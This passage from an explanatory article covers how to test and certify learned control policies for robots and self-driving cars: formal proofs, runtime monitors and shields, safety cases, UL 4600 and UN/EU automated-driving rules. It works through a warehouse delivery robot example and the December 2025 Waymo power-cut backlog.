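| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Inconclusive |

None of the proved properties involved more than six state variables, and none of the six tools compared proved the quadrotor property. Training also affected proof time on the obstacle task, where the proof took 106 seconds for a second network trained to resist adversarial inputs, compared with 865 seconds for the first.

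The proofs cover only small sets of starting states. In the car problem, the starting positions differ by at most 0.05 units in each direction, the headings by 0.01 radians and the speeds by 0.01 units. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, so the results don't cover what happens between steps. The proved properties span 20 to 50 steps, while a 10-minute delivery has 12,000 steps.

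The car's network has about 3,500 parameters. Vision-language-action policies have hundreds of millions or billions, and the camera images they rely on are hard to describe as a mathematical set. For an emergency braking system with a camera, Akinwande and colleagues used a second network that generates an image from the distance to the obstacle. A proof that relies on such a network applies to the images it generates, and a real camera may produce different ones.

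### Does a proof about a model help?

A proof covers only its model and its set of conditions. It doesn't apply if the real floor has less friction than the lowest value in the set, or if the load sways in a way the model omits.

But within the model and the set, a proof covers every case, which no number of random episodes can do. It covers a failure with a probability of one in a billion as well as a common one, and a run of 100 high sensor readings as well as a typical mixture. In the bound for new conditions, a proof reduces p to zero for the conditions it covers, and ε becomes the share of deliveries in which some assumption fails. If that share is 2%, the bound on the collision rate is still 2%.

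A tester can measure how often an assumption fails. In the shelf example, the assumption requires the real robot's position at each step to be within 1 cm of the position the model predicts without a disturbance. If it stays within 1 cm throughout 2,995 independent deliveries drawn from normal use, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the disturbance exceeds its limit in at most 0.1% of deliveries. This takes as many deliveries as testing directly for collisions, but the measured errors also show how much margin remains.

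### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

When the tester can't prove what a policy will do in new conditions, a monitor on the machine can try to detect them. It calculates how much the current situation differs from the tested ones and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. It might measure the distance from the current sensor readings to the nearest ones in the test data, the disagreement between several networks, or the gap between the predicted and actual motion. Comparing predicted and actual motion could detect a slippery film that looks like clean concrete, but only after the robot has started to slip.

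The company needs to test a monitor in kinds of conditions that neither the policy nor the monitor was trained on. It should count missed alarms in those conditions and false alarms in familiar ones. An alarm that comes too late for the robot to stop counts as missed. The company should set the alarm threshold using one group of unfamiliar conditions and measure the error rates on another.

If the monitor misses a share m of new conditions, and the robot always stops safely after an alarm, the bound becomes

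q ≤ (1 − ε)p + εm

The next table uses invented error rates for the monitor, with p at 0.3% and ε at 2%. Every alarm ends the delivery.

| Missed alarms | False alarms | Bound on collisions | Boxes not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no monitor) | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.3% | 11.8% |

Under the earlier limit of 2% on undelivered boxes, the company could use only the setting that misses half of the new conditions. The most sensitive setting would cause about 98 false stops in 1,000 deliveries, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to override them. Letting the robot slow down first, and stop only if the alarm persists, would make false alarms less disruptive, but the robot must also be safe at the slower speed.

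The value of m is uncertain because testers cannot sample conditions they have not thought of. A monitor that detects oil, glare and a tilted camera may still miss film wrap on the floor.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that it predicts to be unsafe, but it can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy. In the earlier braking example, the delivery robot hits a person on a damp floor in dim light. A shield could prevent this by calculating the stopping distance and limiting the speed to about 1.8 m/s. If the shield assumes the friction of a dry floor, however, it will allow the usual 2 m/s, and the robot will still hit the person.

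In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) tested a shield in four simulated driving tasks with four levels of change in the traffic. Safety cost rises as the car gets close to others, and each episode has a total budget for it. At each step, the shield sets a limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, then lowers that limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the proposed action would exceed the limit, the shield chooses the available action with the lowest predicted risk. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

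The baseline was the same policy without a shield, so this result doesn't show whether the adaptive limit is better than a fixed one. The smallest distance to other vehicles or road boundaries shrank in all four tasks, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 in merging traffic. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the shield is not simply making the car keep its distance. A tester would still want to know how the shield prevents collisions before relying on it elsewhere.

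The guarantee that every action stays within the limit assumes that a safe alternative always exists. A car that is too close to a truck may have none. To test a shield, the tester should propose unsafe actions, including from states where little time remains, and check whether the shield replaces them and whether the replacement works. Unnecessary replacements can also reduce the reward. Tomashevskiy proves that if the shield intervenes with a probability of at most η at each step, and each intervention changes the reward by at most Δ, the total discounted reward changes by at most ηΔ/(1 − γ). With η at 1%, Δ at 1 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 1. The formula counts only reward changes at the steps where the shield intervenes, but a robot that brakes unnecessarily may lose more time later.

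### Safe policies on unfamiliar patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether policies trained to respect safety limits still respect them for patients not included in training. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it, and the policy can't observe either property.

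The study compared eight training algorithms, each with an explicit limit on safety costs. Each algorithm trained a policy on one patient for every combination of three treatment types and three age groups, using one-day episodes. The tests used nine other patients per type of diabetes and lasted seven simulated days. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

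Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients in range 83% to 89% of the time. For unseen patients, this fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%. The targets in training included more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. On average, these seven algorithms met both targets for the training patients and missed both for the unseen patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did badly for both groups, keeping training patients in range 37% of the time and unseen patients 39%.

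Training on a single patient makes such a gap likely. Kwon and colleagues used one patient to represent a shortage of patient data, so the results don't show how large the gap would be after training on a varied group of patients.

They then added a shield without retraining the policies. The shield takes the doses that the policy ranks highest, combines them with possible meals, and predicts the patient's glucose over up to two hours. It makes an action less likely if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. The table shows time in range with the shield for two of the stronger algorithms, and the gain in percentage points.

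| Patients | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | 85.6% (+8.1) | 85.5% (+4.7) |
| Type 2 with pump | 93.0% (+14.2) | 95.1% (+13.5) |
| Type 2 without pump | 81.8% (+4.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |

The 13 to 14 point gains that the study emphasises apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. Without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable for three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. The shield chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns a high probability, so it couldn't correct PCPO, whose type 1 patients stayed in range only 35% of the time. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse by causing swings between high and low glucose. Even 95% of time in range leaves patients out of range for more than eight hours a week, and the measure doesn't distinguish a slightly high reading from a dangerously low one.

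The shield guarantees that an action it permits will keep glucose at 70 mg/dL or above over the prediction period with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the probability of its prediction being more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most α. The average prediction error in the tests was 2.8, but this doesn't show how often the prediction was more than 10 mg/dL too high. The guarantee also doesn't cover unsafe actions, which the policy can still choose because the shield only discourages them.

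The study included no real patients, and the prediction model was trained on the same simulator used to test it. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the model's forecasts. The study varied the simulated patients' bodies, which the shield can partly infer from recent readings, so it doesn't show how the shield would handle an event that those readings don't reveal.

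## Deciding whether the evidence supports the claim

Every test result is specific to one policy version, one set of conditions and one simulator or site. The table gives the strongest claim about the delivery robot that each kind of evidence can support, and the claim's assumption that most needs checking.

| Evidence | Strongest statement it supports | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 successes in the unmodified simulator | At most 0.3% of such episodes fail | The episodes were independent |
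| Varied conditions, drawn in the proportions of real use | The simulated failure probability for that mix is below the calculated bound | The mix matches the warehouse |
| A search that finds no failure | The search would probably have found a fault like the planted ones | Real faults are as easy to find as planted ones |
| An estimated probability of rare failures | The policy fails about this often under the assumed distribution | The distribution is right and the sampler missed no failure mode |
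| Paired trials | The simulated success rate is off by a known amount, within a margin | The paired deliveries represent normal use |
| Monitored use | The failure rate at this site in this period was below the calculated bound | Future conditions will resemble past ones |

Only the last two rows involve a real robot, and they are usually based on far fewer episodes than the first four, which are about the simulator. A claim about safety in the warehouse therefore needs several kinds of evidence and an argument that connects them.

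### The safety case

A safety case is a document that sets out this argument. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a stated environment. The main claim splits into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For the delivery robot, the case might look like this:

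| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated collision rate is at most 0.1% | Random episodes with a confidence bound | The collision detector misses light contacts |
| The real robot collides no more often than the simulated one | Paired trials | The simulated tyres grip too well in fast turns |
| The test conditions match the warehouse | Logs of past deliveries | The cleaners have changed their product |
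| The robot stops when it leaves its operational domain | Tests of its monitor in unfamiliar conditions | Film wrap on the floor raises no alarm |
| The installed software is the tested software | Version records | A supplier has updated the motor controller |

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety claim a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, as a cluster of real collisions would. Others undermine the evidence without showing that the claim is false, as a faulty collision detector would. A defeater can also show that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, as when simulated tyres grip better than real ones.

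The company should answer each doubt with evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. One unanswered doubt can leave the main claim unsupported, because the argument needs all five smaller claims to hold. If all five relied on confidence bounds, each bound would need 99% confidence to keep the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% would then take 4,603 episodes without a failure, up from 2,995 at 95% confidence.

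The company that wants to deploy the robot usually writes the safety case, and it has an incentive to collect supporting evidence and overlook doubts. An independent reviewer should therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and have the authority to ask for more tests.

### What the standards and driving rules ask for

UL 4600 is a US standard for products that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case based on claims and provides long lists of points to consider. The third edition, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) reproduces its scope statement, which describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Simulated successes can be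 evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer has to say which claim they support and why the simulator is accurate enough. The first edition says that many of its points also apply to other ground vehicles, though it makes no specific attempt to cover them. A warehouse company could use the lists but would have to add the hazards specific to its own operation.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties of an AI system that can support a claim that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and has listed it for revision since February 2026.

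In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation on fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and they must monitor and report performance after deployment. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the benchmark is an attentive and competent human driver. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

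Authorities can still run tests to check the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal for guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), says the choice of scenarios should depend on the driving feature, its operational domain and the safety case. Assessors could run these tests virtually if the simulator can handle the scenarios.

Neither UN text puts driverless cars on the road by itself. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026) dated 30 July, the UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Countries that signed the other agreement have to decide how much of the Global Technical Regulation to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice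 and Request for Comment* (2026).

The EU already has binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to describe their acceptance criteria and their choice of three kinds of scenario:

- **Nominal scenarios** are foreseeable, non-critical situations within the operational domain.
- **Critical scenarios** include very unlikely events, bad weather, human factors and lost connections.
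- **Failure scenarios** involve faults in the driving system or other parts of the vehicle.

The regulation also sets criteria for judging results from virtual tests. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. By that standard, the delivery robot would have to be at least as safe as staff pushing carts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026. According to the recitals published by Europalov, it adapted several definitions and added safety requirements for automated valet parking, including validation in selected scenarios. It also lifted the limit on the number of valet-parking vehicles that manufacturers can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

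The UN rules have not yet settled a problem posed by policies that consist of one large network. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Japanese paper from October 2026 on driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. The paper warns that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, which makes it harder to find the cause of an accident. It proposes first identifying the issues and then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

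### The verdict on the delivery robot

Suppose the company tests release 3.2 in 3,000 simulated episodes, with conditions drawn at random from the warehouse's records, and sees two collisions. It also runs 200 real deliveries, with conditions drawn the same way, and sees none.

| Test | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, varied conditions | 2 of 3,000 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
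| Real deliveries | 0 of 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Neither result supports the claim. The simulated collision rate of 0.07% is below the 0.1% target, but a robot with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would have two or fewer collisions in 3,000 episodes 42% of the time. The real-world test is weaker evidence still, because its upper bound on the collision rate is about 15 times the target.

The two tests together don't support the claim either. The simulated episodes provide no evidence about collisions that the simulator can't reproduce, and the 200 real deliveries are consistent with such collisions happening in up to 1.5% of deliveries. But the results don't refute the claim, since the true rate could well be below 0.1%. The company has five ways to proceed.

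If the true collision rate in simulation is 1 in 1,500, the company would need a new test of about 50,000 episodes, with up to 38 collisions allowed, for an 80% chance of passing. A test that size may be feasible in simulation, but it would leave the upper bound on the real-world collision rate at 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 real deliveries without a collision.

**A narrower operational domain.** Suppose both collisions happened when a person stepped out in front of the robot on a damp floor in dim light, and 30 of the 3,000 episodes combined those two conditions. Excluding those 30 leaves 2,970 episodes without a collision and a bound of 0.101%, which seems almost low enough. The narrower claim still needs new episodes, because the company chose the exclusion after seeing the failures, and episodes often share conditions by chance. With six factors at four equally likely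 levels, any two episodes have a 47% chance of matching on at least two factors. The warehouse would also have to keep the robot out of the excluded conditions, for example by improving the lighting.

In the earlier braking example, the robot hit a person on a damp floor in dim light at 2 m/s but would have stopped in time at 1.5 m/s. A repaired policy, release 3.3, that slows the robot in dim light would remove a known cause of collisions, but it would not have any test results of its own yet.

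Without further tests, the company could make the weaker claim that the simulated collision rate is at most 0.21%. This is statistically valid because the bound does not depend on the target. However, the original limit was based on how much harm is acceptable, and a disappointing test is no reason to accept more. For the real robot, the claim would have to allow a collision rate of up to 1.5%, or 15 collisions a day at 1,000 daily deliveries.

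**Supervised use.** The robot could start work with a person beside it who can stop it at any moment. In the next table, we assume that the 200 real deliveries count towards the total and that the company ends the trial at the first failure.

| Deliveries so far without a failure | 95% upper bound | Next stage | Failures the bound allows in that stage, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 deliveries | 4.5 |
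| 500 | 0.6% | 500 deliveries | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,995 deliveries | 6 |

The last column shows why the supervisor has to stay until the end. Its values don't fall steadily, because each later stage is longer. A stop by the supervisor should count as a failure unless a replay shows that the robot would have stopped by itself. Otherwise, good supervision would make an unsafe robot look safe. The trial also has to include the usual share of damp floors, so three dry weeks in August would not be enough.

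The best plan is to repair the policy first, because the cause of the two collisions is clear and slowing down in dim light has little downside. The company should then test release 3.3 on fresh simulated episodes and, if it passes, use it under supervision until it has completed 2,995 real deliveries without a failure, not counting the 200 by release 3.2.

Near misses can give an earlier warning during this period. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a European Commission paper on such indicators, which used recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The company can use such an indicator to decide when to pause a trial, but the indicator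 doesn't replace a count of collisions.

### Retesting after a change

Suppose the company runs release 3.3 on the same 3,000 episodes and sees no collisions. The formula for a perfect record gives a bound of 0.0999%, just under the target. The result is not valid evidence for the claim, because the engineers made the repair after studying failures in those episodes. A repair that fixed only those two cases, and left the collision rate in new episodes at 1 in 1,500, would also produce no collisions in this test. A fresh test of 2,995 episodes would have an 86% chance of showing at least one collision after such a repair.

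The company should turn the two old failures into regression tests and rerun them on every later release to check that the known faults have not returned. The simulated person should step out when the robot is a set distance away. If the person instead stepped out ten seconds after the start, the slower release 3.3 wouldn't have reached that point and would pass without meeting the person. The tests should also include nearby conditions, such as slightly lower friction, in case the repair works only for the exact original values. As with a guided search, the pass rate on these tests doesn't estimate the failure probability.

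As in the earlier example of ten floor types, each new test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. The company can divide the permitted 5% risk of passing an unsafe policy among the tests, giving 2.5% to the first and halving the share for each later test. The first three tests then need 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 episodes without a failure.

Earlier results can sometimes carry over to a new version. Suppose release 3.3 is the old network plus a rule that limits speed in dim light, and dim light occurs in 10% of deliveries. In the other 90%, both releases send identical commands, so the old bound of 0.21% still covers collisions there. If 299 fresh episodes in dim light produce no collision, the rate in dim light is at most 1%, and the overall bound is

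0.21% + 10% × 1% = 0.31%

This holds with at least 90% confidence. The argument reduces the testing needed, but it can't reach 0.1%. If the company had retrained the network instead, the old count would not apply to the new network.

Version records matter for the same reason. The EU regulation defines an identification number for the driving software relevant to a vehicle's approval. The company should store a similar number with every episode, along with the versions of the simulator and the robot's other software.

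### The San Francisco power cut

So far, the delivery robot has worked alone. A company that deploys 50 of them also has to consider failures that affect many at once, as happened to Waymo's driverless taxis.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped across the city, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and so many did this at once that a backlog built up and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment,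 and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

This is Waymo's own explanation, and it doesn't include the number of cars that stopped. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so lost connections may have contributed. In either case, the cars stopped because of a shared cause, and they all depended on help from outside the vehicle.

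To see how such a backlog arises, suppose one operator answers requests from 50 delivery robots. Each answer takes a minute and each robot asks about once an hour, so the operator is busy about 80% of the time and keeps up. Then the lights fail, and every working robot asks again five minutes after its last answer. The operator can still answer only one request a minute, which is as many as five working robots produce, so the queue grows until about 45 of the 50 robots are standing still. A test with a single robot would not reveal this, because the operator would answer each request within a minute.

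Robots can also block each other. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

A single robot's average failure rate doesn't show how likely many robots are to stop at once. Suppose each of 50 robots stands still 1% of the time. If they stop independently, the chance that ten or more are standing still at a given moment is less than 1 in 10 billion. If the same network failures stop every robot, all 50 stand still together 1% of the time. They could realistically block a fire exit in the second case, even though each robot's failure rate is the same in both.

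A fleet also collects less evidence when its trials share the same conditions. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are a large sample of intersections, but they all happened during one citywide power cut. The 2,995 deliveries that 50 robots made in three days shared one short stretch of weather, one network and one cleaning schedule, so they provide less evidence than 2,995 independent deliveries would.

To test for shared failures, the company should simulate all 50 robots together and cut the power, the network or the remote support while they work. It should also install new releases on a few robots first, because a faulty update can affect every robot that receives it. Waymo responded to the power cut by sending its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional outages. The update addresses a known fault, but the new version needs its own tests, including in a large outage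 where that information is late or wrong.

### How much to show before deployment

After the power cut, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a news story carried by LexisNexis that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, given how they had responded to a blackout. The best argument for requiring proof is that gradual learning fails for rare disasters. A company can't improve its response to earthquakes over a hundred small ones if the first large one stops its whole fleet, and the people in the street never agreed to take part in the test. Long experience doesn't remove the problem, since Waymo had already driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver when the power failed.

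The best argument for learning about safety during use is that complete proof beforehand is often impossible. If a regulator required the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, it would in effect ban self-driving cars. Delay also does harm if the current alternative is more dangerous, and some conditions become known only through use.

Comparing the robot with carts shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose staff pushing carts cause two collisions per 1,000 deliveries. If the robot's true rate is the 0.07% seen in simulation, each day of delay causes more than one avoidable collision. If it is 1.5%, which the real deliveries haven't ruled out, each day of use adds 13. The evidence so far doesn't show which figure is closer to the true rate, so the decision depends on how much harm the company can prevent while it finds out. In a warehouse aisle, a supervisor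 with a stop button can prevent most of it, but nobody can supervise every car in a city that way.

The UN rules combine both approaches, requiring a demonstration of safety before approval and monitoring afterwards. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

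The power cut supports testing first more than it supports learning in use. Waymo knew that its cars sometimes sent confirmation requests at dark signals, and large power cuts are foreseeable, so it could have predicted a backlog with a calculation like the one for the 50 robots. Learning in use is easier to justify when failures are minor, separate and quick to correct. The warehouse company can reasonably learn from scraped shelves during supervised use, but before the first delivery it should show that 50 robots will stop clear of the fire exits when the network fails.
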